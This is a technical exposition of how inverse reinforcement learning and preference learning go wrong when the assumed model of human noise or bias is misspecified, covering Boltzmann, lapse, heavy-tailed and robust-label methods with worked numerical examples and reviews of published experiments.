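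The conditions allow noise that looks nothing like the Boltzmann formula. Suppose that a person deliberately takes the best of three roads 90% of the time and picks one of the three at random otherwise. Overall, the person takes the best road 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3%, even if the second road is nearly as good as the first and the third is terrible. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers which road is best. But it also infers that the other two are equally good, so it has no reason to avoid the terrible road if the best one closes. Such noise therefore fails the stricter standard, which requires a correct ranking of all policies.

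The guarantee also assumes that the learner observes the whole policy, but learners often observe only some situations and extrapolate to others. For example, a driver might value a unit of scenery at 2 and a unit of speed at 1, and take the worse road in 10% of choices whatever is at stake. The learner observes some choices between roads that differ by one unit of scenery, and others between roads that differ by half a unit of speed. The driver takes the better road 90% of the time in both, so at β̂ = 1 the learner infers a reward gap of 2.2 in both, which makes scenery worth 2.2 per unit and speed 4.4. The learner ranks the roads correctly in every choice it observed, but it picks the wrong road when one offers an extra unit of scenery and the other an extra unit of speed.

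### Why systematic error breaks the condition

Even large symmetric noise leaves the best action slightly more frequent than the others, but a systematic error pushes choices in one direction and can make a worse action the most frequent. With the faulty app, for example, the river road is the better choice but is chosen only 36.6% of the time.

A smaller bias reverses only weaker preferences. If the app is wrong on 20% of mornings, the commuter still takes the river road 58% of the time. The learner infers a preference of 0.34 for it, which is too small but has the right sign. A commuter who preferred the river road by less than about 0.51 would take the highway more often than the river road, and the learner would infer a preference for the highway. Any such bias violates the theorem's conditions, since they must hold for every possible reward, but the learner can still get the sign of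 strong preferences right.

Wrong assumptions about how people value the future cause a similar problem. Suppose someone halves the value of anything a day away and therefore usually takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow. A learner that assumes a daily discount of 10% infers that tomorrow's option is worth less than about 11. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard noise models is robust to a wrong discount rate, except where actions don't affect what happens next. They presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct optimal policies, but did not analyze that case. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error in the reward and finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

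### Alice and the nine-day task

In the main example of Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to earn a reward R by completing a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or waits, at no cost. If she works, she later receives R minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows the costs and has to infer R.

Without errors, Alice would do the task on the first day if R exceeded the cost and never do it otherwise. Instead, she waits until the last day to do it.

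People who discount *hyperbolically* often behave this way. They divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, so a short delay matters much more today than in the future. Suppose that k is 1, R is 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Alice values working today at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. The next morning she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the ninth day she works, because the alternative is to get nothing.

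Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference with two models. The first assumed that Alice plans optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size, so the learner inferred R and the noise level together. After Alice had waited six days, the learner was very confident that R was too small to justify the work, meaning that she did not care about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the posterior mean of R jumped back to slightly above its prior mean.

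A simplified example shows how this happens. Alice either cares about the task or doesn't, and she either makes no errors or decides each day by tossing a coin. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations.

| Observed so far | Probability that Alice does not care | Probability that she tosses coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 1 day of waiting | 75% | 50% |
| 3 days of waiting | 90% | 20% |
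| 6 days of waiting | 98.5% | 3% |
| 8 days of waiting | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 days of waiting, then work | 50% | 100% |

The first day of waiting rules out an Alice who cares and makes no errors. An errorless Alice who does not care would wait on every further day, while an Alice who chooses by coin toss would wait only half the time. When Alice works on the ninth day, that rules out the errorless Alice who does not care. Only the coin-toss explanation is left, and coin tosses carry no information about what Alice wants.

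Inferring the noise level therefore protects the learner only after it has spent several days almost sure of something false. An assistant acting on that belief might have cancelled the task. Afterwards, the learner discards its most informative evidence, which is that Alice started tedious work at the last possible moment. Someone who did not care would hardly do that, but the learner treats it as one more accident. Its model does not include her bias, so it can explain her behavior only by inferring a high noise level.

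Repeating the task would not help in the stripped-down version. If Alice finished ten such tasks in a row, each on the ninth day, the learner would still put the probability that she cares at 50%. A coin-tosser would produce that record about once in 10²⁷ attempts, but the posterior stays the same because no other candidate explains the record better. Unlike the road choices with the faulty app, Alice's regular timing visibly conflicts with the learner's predictions, so the researcher could discover the problem by comparing the two.

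In Steinhardt and Evans's second model, Alice could be either a noisy optimal planner or a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown discount rate k. The model never assigned a high probability to her not caring, because a discounter who cares also waits. When a model includes the right bias, the ninth day is informative too. If k is known to be 1, waiting eight days and then working implies that R lies between 2 and 3.

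Alice loses only a tiny amount with each day she waits, but she makes this error eight times in the same direction, and that repetition misleads the learner.

### When the wrong reward predicts better

Adding the true explanation to the candidates may not be enough if the learner's version of it is slightly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a minor mistake about how the person plans could bring its accuracy below 99%.

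The explanation with the goal does somewhat better when judged by likelihood than by a count of correct predictions. Suppose the first explanation gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day and the final step a probability of 1%. The explanation with the goal then has the higher likelihood if it gives every observed action a probability of at least 95%. At 90%, the likelihood ratio is about 140 to 1 in favor of the first explanation. A learner that accepts the wrong explanation would predict that the person will keep doing the boring task even if a shortcut to the goal appears.

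Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that real data are richer. A student's choice of what to read, for example, would be better explained by an exam than by a love of reading. They reply that researchers have expected rich data to favor the right model before and been disappointed. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but language models that treated text as a simple chain of words had predicted it better than models built around trees.

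### Counting a habit as many choices

Even when the reward the learner considers most probable is the right one, the learner can be far too confident in it, because the Boltzmann model treats every choice as an independent draw. Suppose the river road is worth either 1 more or 1 less than the highway, with equal prior probabilities, and β is 1. The learner sees the commuter take the river road on four mornings.

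If these were four independent decisions, the odds for the river road would be exp(4), or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. But the commuter may have decided only once, on the first morning, and repeated that choice out of habit. In that case the odds are exp(1), and the probability is 73%.

| Mornings on the same road | If each is a new decision | If all are one habit |
|---|---|---|
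| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% |

Of the commuters who form a habit this way, 27% settle on the road they like less. After four mornings, the learner is 98% sure of the wrong reward for each of these commuters. A model in which people choose whole policies instead of single actions would count the habit as one choice.

Partial dependence has a milder effect. If the faulty app's false reports came in spells of ten trips instead of on random mornings, the river road's average share would still be 36.6%, but the learner would have far fewer independent observations than trips. The intervals given earlier for the highway's advantage would need to be about 2.5 times as wide to reflect the estimate's real variability.

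### Tempering the posterior

One repair is to give the data less weight. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate:

posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × likelihood(r)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior. In the habit example, η = 1/4 reduces the odds from exp(4) to exp(1), which restores the correct probability of 73%. After ten mornings, the correct η would be 1/10.

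Tempering and assuming a lower β have the same effect when the candidates are equal and opposite gaps, but they differ when the gap can be any number. Suppose the commuter takes the river road on 73 of 100 mornings. A learner with β̂ = 1 infers a gap of about 1, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.44. Tempering with η = 1/4 leaves the estimate at 1 under a flat prior and doubles the width of the interval. Assuming β̂ = 1/4 instead moves the estimate to 4.

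For the same reason, tempering does not lead the learner to the true reward. Raising every likelihood to the power η multiplies every log likelihood by η and leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) states more generally that where tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they converge on the same candidates, whatever the learning rate. With the faulty app and η = 1/10, the learner needs about 200 trips instead of 20 to become 99.5% sure that the commuter prefers the highway, so tempering only gives a designer more time to notice the mistake.

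In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report experiments in which tempering improved the answer itself. They fitted curves to data in which about half the points were scattered randomly around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it, but their model assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was the best-fitting candidate and described the true average relationship, yet ordinary Bayesian inference favored increasingly complicated curves as data accumulated. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by how well the learner predicts each point from the earlier ones. In one run with 100 points, this gave an η of about 0.4 and good predictions.

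These experiments show that convergence to the best-fitting candidate requires conditions that can fail in simple problems, and that tempering can restore it. The tempered learner estimated the average correctly because the best-fitting candidate had the correct average. In the faulty app example, the best-fitting reward gives the highway a higher value, so converging to it sooner or more reliably would not help.

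Choosing η is also difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen tried the Bayesian approach of inferring it along with everything else, and found that this did not reduce the weight of the data nearly enough. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) call how to choose η in practice an open question. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data, can drive η toward zero or infinity as the data set grows.

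A single η also cannot suit every part of a reward. If someone repeats each weekday route four times out of habit but chooses each weekend route afresh, η = 1/4 corrects the learner's confidence about weekdays but makes it too unsure about weekends. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes more generally that one learning rate usually cannot give the right spread for all parameters.

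Andrews and colleagues propose intervals that account for the distance from the best-fitting value to the true parameter. The intervals are centered on the best-fitting value and widen as the model's misfit grows, without assuming any limit on how wrong the model is. They guarantee correct average coverage for a particular class of priors, but they need data that could contradict the model. The faulty app provides no such data. Its one unknown gap can always be chosen to fit the one observed frequency, so there is no misfit and the interval doesn't widen.

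## Rare large errors under light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise models

One large mistake can outweigh many ordinary choices if the learner's noise model assigns such mistakes almost no probability. A lower β̂ or a tempered posterior makes the learner less confident, but neither changes which of two opposite rewards it prefers. A heavier-tailed model can change this preference because it limits how much the learner concludes from any one choice. But the learner then also gives little weight to a large, unusual choice that the person made on purpose.

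### How fast mistakes become rarer

Suppose a person chooses between two options whose values differ by g. The main noise models differ in how the chance of picking the worse option falls as g grows.

The *sparsemax* model gives zero probability to any action whose value lies below a certain threshold. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) derives it by replacing the usual entropy in the maximum entropy argument, the average of −log P(a | s), with a version of Tsallis entropy, half the average of 1 − P(a | s). With two options whose values differ by g, the chance of a mistake is (1 − g/α)/2 when g is smaller than α and zero otherwise, where α sets the noise level. Lee and colleagues wanted zero probabilities because a Boltzmann policy with many actions spreads noticeable probability over things an expert would never do. Their method imitates an expert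 by matching average features of behavior. If a learner instead used sparsemax as a likelihood, one slip like the half-asleep commuter's would permanently rule out the true reward.

The *probit* model adds normally distributed noise to the values, so when the gap g is large, the probability of a mistake falls roughly as exp(−k²g²/2), where k sets the noise level. Under the Boltzmann model, it falls roughly as exp(−βg).

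Cauchy noise has much heavier tails. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, gives its choice curve, from which the chance of a mistake at gap g is 1/2 − arctan(cg)/π, where c again sets the noise level. For large gaps this is close to 1/(πcg), so doubling the gap only about halves the chance. Under Student-t noise, the chance also falls as a power of the gap when the gap is large, and it falls faster with more degrees of freedom. Cauchy noise is Student-t noise with one degree of freedom.

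In a *lapse model* the chance never falls below a floor. The person usually follows the Boltzmann formula but with probability ε picks an option at random, whatever is at stake:

P(mistake) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(βg))

The first four models in the table have the same chance of a mistake at a gap of 1. The last row is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and an added 5% lapse rate.

| Noise model | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 |
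|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 26.9% | 3.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Probit | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.10% | 1 in 2.8 billion |
| Boltzmann | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0.67% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Cauchy | 26.9% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Boltzmann with lapses | 28.0% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

Except for sparsemax, the models are hard to tell apart at gaps of 1 and 2. A researcher who checks a noise model only on everyday choices could therefore miss a very large error in its tail.

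### How much one blunder proves

When two candidate rewards assign opposite signs to every gap, a choice across a gap of g multiplies the odds between them by the chance of a correct choice divided by the chance of a mistake. Under the Boltzmann model this ratio is exp(βg), so the log odds change by βg, which grows without limit as the gap grows. Under the lapse model the ratio cannot exceed (2 − ε)/ε. At a lapse rate of 5% this limit is 39, so no single choice can change the log odds by more than about 3.7.

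Suppose the learner starts with equal priors and sees 21 choices. Twenty of them have a gap of 0.5, and 16 of these favor the true reward while four oppose it. The last choice is a blunder across a gap of 10. With the same noise levels as before, the learner reaches these conclusions:

| Noise model | Log odds from 20 small choices | Log odds from the blunder | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
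| Sparsemax | +5.6 | −∞ | 0 |
| Probit | +5.9 | −21.7 | 1 in 7 million |
| Boltzmann | +6.0 | −10.0 | 1.8% |
| Cauchy | +6.5 | −3.3 | 96% |
| Boltzmann with lapses | +5.7 | −3.7 | 88% |

Changing β̂ would not correct the Boltzmann learner's inference, because its log odds are β̂ × (6 − 10), which is negative for every positive β̂.

Assuming even a very small lapse rate makes a large difference. The probability of the true reward is 18% if the learner assumes that one choice in 1,000 is a lapse, 66% if it assumes one in 100, and 93% if it assumes one in five.

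### When the person meant it

The same 21 choices could come from someone whose true reward is the other one. Suppose the learner is inferring whether a shopper cares more about price or safety. On 16 of 20 small purchases the shopper picks the cheaper product without thinking, but after weeks of research pays far more for the safer car. If the shopper cares more about safety, the Boltzmann learner assigns 98% probability to the right answer, while the learner with the lapse model assigns 88% to the wrong one.

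Higher stakes don't help the second learner. If the gap for the car were 100 instead of 10, it would still assign an 88% probability to the shopper caring more about price. A second car-sized choice in favor of safety would lower that probability to 16%, because two lapses in a row are unlikely. But many of the most important decisions happen only once. The 21 choices alone don't show whether the large one was careless or deliberate, so the learner would need other evidence, such as how long the shopper took to decide.

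### Why lapses can be harmless to a Boltzmann learner

Skalse and Abate's theorem on harmless noise forms implies that lapses leave a Boltzmann learner's optimal policies correct, because lapses don't change which action is most frequent. The theorem assumes that the learner observes the full policy and that the reward is unrestricted, so it is consistent with the blunder example.

A person with a 5% lapse rate chooses the better of two options about 97.5% of the time when their rewards differ by 10. Given this frequency, a Boltzmann learner would infer a gap of 3.7, which is too small but has the right sign. In the example, the learner's data included only one choice at that gap, and for one person in 40 that choice is a mistake.

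If the reward is restricted, lapses can mislead the learner even with unlimited data. Suppose a driver values a unit of scenery at 1 and a unit of speed at 0.7, with β = 1 and a 5% lapse rate. The roads differ by ten units of scenery in about half of the choices and by one unit of speed in about half. In the remaining 1%, one road has an extra unit of scenery and the other an extra unit of speed. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1, no lapses and fixed weights per unit infers about 0.37 for scenery and 0.65 for speed, so it wrongly favors the faster road in the rare trade-offs. An unrestricted reward could fit a separate reward difference to each kind of choice and would rank the roads correctly in all three.

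In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) tested ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which makes no allowance for lapses, on a 5-by-5 grid with 200 simulated paths to a goal in each run. When fewer than 70% of the steps were random, the inferred reward led to the goal in all 100 runs, and at 80% it failed in 17. Perdikis also distorted random parts of the policy, keeping the same distortion in all 200 paths, and this sometimes caused failure even when it affected only 5% of the policy's entries. Yet the rewards inferred under these fixed distortions stayed closer to those from perfect paths, deviating by at most about 35%, compared with 120% under the heaviest random noise. Independent random steps changed the inferred reward values a great deal but mostly left the best action the most frequent one. The grid is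 tiny and has a single goal, so these percentages would not carry over to harder problems.

Yamasaki used simulated contests between players to test the effect of assuming the wrong tail. The winners followed the Cauchy curve, but one method assumed the logistic curve, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. The other method alternated between estimating the players' strengths and estimating the curve itself, which could take any nondecreasing shape. With 25 matches per pair and most pairs available for training, agreement with the results of the remaining pairs rose only from about 0.79 with the logistic curve to 0.80 with the estimated curve, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of the gain probably came from declaring ties between players the data could not separate. The test conditions also limited the harm from assuming the wrong tail, because few pairs of players differed greatly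 in strength and Yamasaki fitted both methods by squared error, which limits the influence of a surprising result.

Ignoring lapses also distorts the estimated noise level, sometimes by a lot. Psychologists who study perception fit similar curves to the share of correct answers at different stimulus strengths, and Wichmann and Hill showed in 2001 that ignored lapses bias these curves. Suppose a learner knows the gaps, sees equally many choices at gaps of 1 and 10, and wants to estimate β. If the true β is 1 and the person lapses 5% of the time, the few lapses at the large gap pull the best-fitting Boltzmann model's β down to about 0.43. That model predicts 61% correct choices at a gap of 1, where the person actually gets 72% right.

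### A reliability for every action

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, built a heavy-tailed model for IRL by giving every observed action its own rationality coefficient. They call this coefficient the action's reliability and let it range from 0 to 1. They assume that most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong, so most reliabilities should be near 1 and a few near 0. To express this, they write

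reliability = exp(−γ²)

and give γ a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−b·|γ|). This prior has a sharp peak at zero, where the reliability is 1, and long tails, where it is nearly 0. A normal prior would penalize large values of γ so heavily that the learner could not fully dismiss a bad action.

Averaging the Boltzmann formula over this prior with b = 1.5 gives a chance of a mistake of about 6% at a gap of 10 and about 2% at a gap of 100. This chance falls more slowly than any power of the gap, so the tail is heavier than under Cauchy noise.

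The learner knows neither the reward nor the reliabilities, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. It starts with a guess at the reward.
2. For each action, it estimates the expected reliability under the current reward. An action that looks terrible under that reward gets a low value.
3. It infers the reward again with Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method, giving unreliable actions less weight.
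4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

The second step has no exact formula, so Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace prior as a mixture of normal distributions and approximate the result by sampling, using fewer than 80 samples on average. Because the algorithm evaluates each action using its current reward estimate, a bad estimate could make it disregard good evidence, and alternating procedures of this kind can get stuck at such a solution.

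In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues used one reliability for each path instead of one for each action. They first simulated agents on grids with random costs, with reliabilities averaging 0.9 for nine tenths of the paths and 0.1 for the rest. The Laplace version recovered the rewards more accurately than a version with a normal prior, and both did better than Ramachandran and Amir's method with a fixed coefficient of 1. The Laplace version was also the best at identifying the unreliable paths. These simulations favored the method because the data came from almost the same model that it fits.

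They then used more than 3,000 taxi trips from an area of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. In the training data, 10% of the trips were obvious detours or trips without a passenger. The test trips all carried passengers. On a typical test trip, the Laplace version gave the driver's actual moves an average probability of around 96%, clearly higher than the other two methods gave them. It also identified empty taxis better than the other methods on each of four days. As with the Pittsburgh taxis, the true costs are unknown, so these results measure only prediction.

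However, the drivers of empty taxis were looking for passengers, which is a different goal rather than a mistake. Setting their trips aside was right here because the researchers wanted to learn what matters to drivers with passengers. If one person pursued one goal on most days and another on a few, the same method could treat the second goal as noise.

### Mislabeled comparisons

The same problem arises when people compare two robot movements or two answers from a language model. Someone who clicks the wrong button labels the worse option as the better one. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own offset δ, which the learner adds to the reward gap before applying the Boltzmann formula. A large offset can explain a label that contradicts the reward. To keep most offsets at zero, the method, R³M, adds a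 penalty of λ × |δ| for each label. For a given reward, the best offset is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0 )

where the gap is the inferred reward of the option the person chose minus that of the other. The method limits how strongly a label pulls on the reward. Under the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood, the pull of a badly contradicted label approaches 1 per unit of gap, while R³M holds it at λ.

But the total evidence from a blunder still grows in proportion to the gap. In the example with 21 choices and λ = 0.2, the small choices favor the true reward by 2.4 in penalized log likelihood, and the blunder counts against it by 2.5. With R³M, the true reward loses narrowly instead of by a wide margin, but R³M doesn't cap the evidence from a blunder as a lapse model does.

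Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the inferred reward. If there are no more corrupted labels than rewards to estimate, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data. But the proof sets the penalty so high that the best offset is zero for every label. This penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above, where the logarithm is minus infinity. R³M is then ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the offsets.

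In one test, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward gaps, the most harmful kind of mistake for a Boltzmann learner, and then trained simulated robots. The table shows the robots' return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, first for the standard method and then for R³M.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
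| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods mostly failed when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a label's pull to fall to zero as the label becomes more implausible, which is stricter than limiting the pull. They prove that the standard logistic loss and four variants of it lack this property, which statisticians call *redescending*. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's pull by the probability that the current model gives to that label, raised to a power γ. For a flipped label with a gap of 10 and their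 default γ of 2, this factor is about two in a billion.

One of those variants, C-DPO, assumes that a share c of the labels is wrong, as a lapse model would. But it averages the log losses for the label as given and its reverse, whereas a lapse model averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. With C-DPO, a choice between options whose rewards differ by g still changes the log odds between opposite rewards by (1 − 2c) × g. This is equivalent to lowering β, so the blunder in the example still determines which reward is inferred. The lapse likelihood is redescending, because once a gap is large, making it larger hardly changes the probability of a mistake.

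Fujisawa and colleagues tested their method, Hölder-DPO, by flipping labels at random, regardless of the reward gap between the two responses. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of multilingual conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while one trained with the standard loss won 58%.

The share of wrong labels in real data is much harder to estimate. For Anthropic's widely used collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% are wrong, while Bukharin and colleagues found nonzero offsets for only 1.2%. Both figures depend on the method's settings. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped exactly 40% of the labels in a simpler task, their estimate ranged from 24% to 44% as they varied γ between 1 and 8. Many of the dialogue pairs their method removed contained two answers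 to a harmful request, both giving information the model should have withheld. An inconsistent label on such a pair may be due more to the poor options than to a mistake by the person labeling it.

### Counting choices instead of weighing them

Some methods do not assume a particular noise model. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) bounds the loss of a learner that recommends actions and then sees what an expert does. The bound grows with the total size of the expert's errors, so one error of size 10 weakens the guarantee as much as 20 errors of size 0.5. Large and small errors trade off in the same way under the Boltzmann model.

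Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ignore the size of the gap instead. Their learner asks an investor to choose between pairs of portfolios and tries to identify which of several risk measures the investor wants to minimize. They assume only that the investor picks the preferred portfolio with some probability above one half on every question. Fixed-probability errors are also a common way to simulate human mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, includes conditions based on flipping 10% and 20% of labels.

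The learner checks only whether the answer agrees with each candidate. An answer multiplies the odds between two candidates by at most exp(κ), however large the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest a κ of 0.2, which fits an investor who is right 55% of the time, so one answer changes the odds by at most 22%. In the example with 21 choices, 16 count for the true reward and five against it, so its probability is 90%.

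The probability of the true measure provably approaches 1 exponentially fast in the number of questions if the measure is among the candidates and the learner sometimes picks questions at random. In simulations with 19 candidates, about 100 questions were enough for a preliminary identification even when the investor was right only 60% of the time. With the same settings, the proven bound guarantees nothing until the learner has asked more than a trillion questions.

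Counting votes discards information if the investor takes more care when more is at stake, because a correct answer to an easy question counts as much as an answer that is almost a guess. The guarantee also holds only if the investor is right more often than not on every question. An investor who consistently misreads one kind of portfolio would violate that condition, however little weight each answer has.

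## Simulated and human tests of a wrong noise level

The theory does not establish how much harm a wrong β does when a learner has only a few observations. Ghosal and colleagues measured this in simulations and then with seven people. Overestimating β led to poor rewards, while underestimating it did little harm. When the simulated person actually chose according to the Boltzmann model, a short calibration phase removed almost all of the harm.

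### Measuring β with a known reward

The simulations take place on 10-by-10 grids. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four cell colors, and the bottom right corner is a goal where the path ends. The learner considers 1,000 candidate rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. It receives one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Demonstrations:** the person steers a path through the grid.
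- **Comparisons:** the person picks the better of two finished paths.
- **Emergency stops:** the person sees the path that a robot plans to take and chooses where to halt it.

The learner first estimates β from feedback about rewards that it already knows. The simulated person pursues four randomly chosen rewards and gives five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then selects the β̂ that makes all 20 pieces most likely. For comparisons, this is the β̂ at which the model's expected reward equals the reward of the paths that the person chose. For example, if the paths in each of the 20 pairs differ in reward by 1 and the person picks the better path 15 times, the odds are 3 to 1 and β̂ is log 3, or about 1.1.

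The person then pursues a reward that the learner does not know and gives five more pieces of feedback. Three learners infer this reward. One uses the fitted β̂, one uses the default of 1, and one knows the true β. Each plans a path using its posterior mean reward, and the score is the normalized regret:

regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

The three R terms are the true rewards earned by planning with the inferred reward, by moving at random, and by planning with the true reward. If these are 8, 2 and 10, the regret is 0.25. A learner that does worse than random movement has a regret above 1.

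For all three kinds of feedback, the learner that fitted β did about as well as the one that knew it. The average error in β̂ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. Errors this small are possible only if the options often differ greatly in reward. If a person is right 75% of the time, 20 comparisons between options whose rewards differ by 1 give β̂ a standard error of about 0.5, while 20 comparisons with a difference of 10 give one of about 0.05.

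The default learner did much worse than the other two when the person's true β was far below 1. When the true β was above 1, its regret was about the same as theirs, but its estimates of the four color rewards were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this difference arises because adding a constant to every reward can leave behavior unchanged. Another likely cause is that when many candidate rewards remain plausible, the learner averages over them, which shrinks its estimate toward zero. If only the colors mattered, an estimate that halved every color reward would still produce the right path.

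This asymmetry appeared after just five pieces of feedback, and theory also favors a low β̂ when feedback is scarce. In gridworld experiments, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* paired each of four true values of β with each of four assumed values and gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. It measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, compared with the demonstrator. With little data, the learner did best when β̂ was deliberately set below the true β. The effect of a wrong β̂ changed with more demonstrations, though a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

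### When the person is biased

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic errors. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards, a person with an extremal bias attends mainly to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person computes distorted values and then applies the Boltzmann formula to those values with β = 1.

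The default learner therefore assumes the right amount of randomness but the wrong values. Fitting β̂ still reduced regret for myopia and for the extremal bias. With myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β̂ from 1 to 0.5 also brought the default learner closer to the fitted learner, and raising β̂ to 5 made the default learner worse. This suggests that a lower β̂ partly compensates for a bias by treating some of the errors it causes as noise.

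One test combined moderate myopia with a moderate extremal bias:

| Learner | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default, β̂ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β̂ | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Correct model of the biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The gap between the last two learners could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between the first two is slightly less than two standard errors if the runs are independent.

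Fitting did not help with optimism, and regret grew as the person became more optimistic or more pessimistic. For the other biases too, a large gap to the correct model often remained. When the person was myopic, fitting helped substantially if the feedback was comparisons, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant if the feedback was emergency stops. In a simulated car on a three-lane road, fitting helped with both myopia and the extremal bias.

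A single β cannot correct errors that most of the data share. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* trained a language model on comparisons in which three labels favored a biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. If every label has the same β, the learned reward favors the biased answer whatever the value of β, because changing β only rescales the reward. The reward favors the correct answer only if the β for the labels that chose it is more than three times the β for the other labels.

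On the larger of two benchmarks, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 reduced this to about 1.7%. When a second language model judged which answers were biased, and the learner lowered β for labels that favored them, accuracy rose to 67.6%. Most of this gain comes from the judge's ability to identify bias. For the four kinds of bias that the judge identified correctly less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than with a fixed β.

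### Why a fitted β sometimes fails

To find out why fitting worked for some biases but not others, Ghosal and colleagues calculated what a learner would infer from unlimited demonstrations, which removes sampling error.

They first checked whether the best β̂ stays the same when the person pursues a different reward. If it doesn't, calibrating on four rewards won't reliably give the best β̂ for the fifth. The best β̂ was stable for myopia but varied more for optimism.

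They then fixed the true reward and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the biased person's behavior and the behavior the Boltzmann model predicts under each of the other rewards. For some strengths of optimism and pessimism, the model predicted the behavior badly under every reward, but for myopia it predicted the behavior well under some rewards.

But when the simulated person was extremely myopic, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted learner did worse than one with the correct model, even though β̂ was stable and the divergences were close to zero. All the rewards fit about equally well, so the behavior gave little evidence about which one was true. This is probably because someone who barely looks beyond the next step sees only small differences in value between actions. At β = 1, a person choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.5 picks the better one only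 62% of the time, so the myopic person moves almost at random under any of the rewards.

With the extremal bias, the fitted learner matched the correct model when the divergences were well spread out. But a wide spread means only that the learner can tell the candidates apart. For it to infer the reward well, the true reward must also be the closest candidate, or nearly so. With the commuter's faulty app, the two candidates were easy to tell apart, but the false one was closer. The diagnosis also starts from the true reward, so a researcher cannot run it on a real person whose reward is unknown.

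### Choosing which question to ask

A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, first to predict which question will be most useful and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had the learner pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of its posterior.

On the grids, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback only when β was high. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even though the person was equally noisy in both. This is despite the fact that a person giving a demonstration selects from all possible paths and not just two.

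Suppose a diner has one of four tastes: hot food over bland, bland over hot, sweet over sour, or sour over sweet. The preferred dish is worth 1, its opposite −1, and every other dish 0. The menu has one hot, one bland, one sweet and one sour dish, plus 20 neutral ones. The learner can either let the diner order anything or offer a choice of two dishes. It needs two bits of information to identify the taste.

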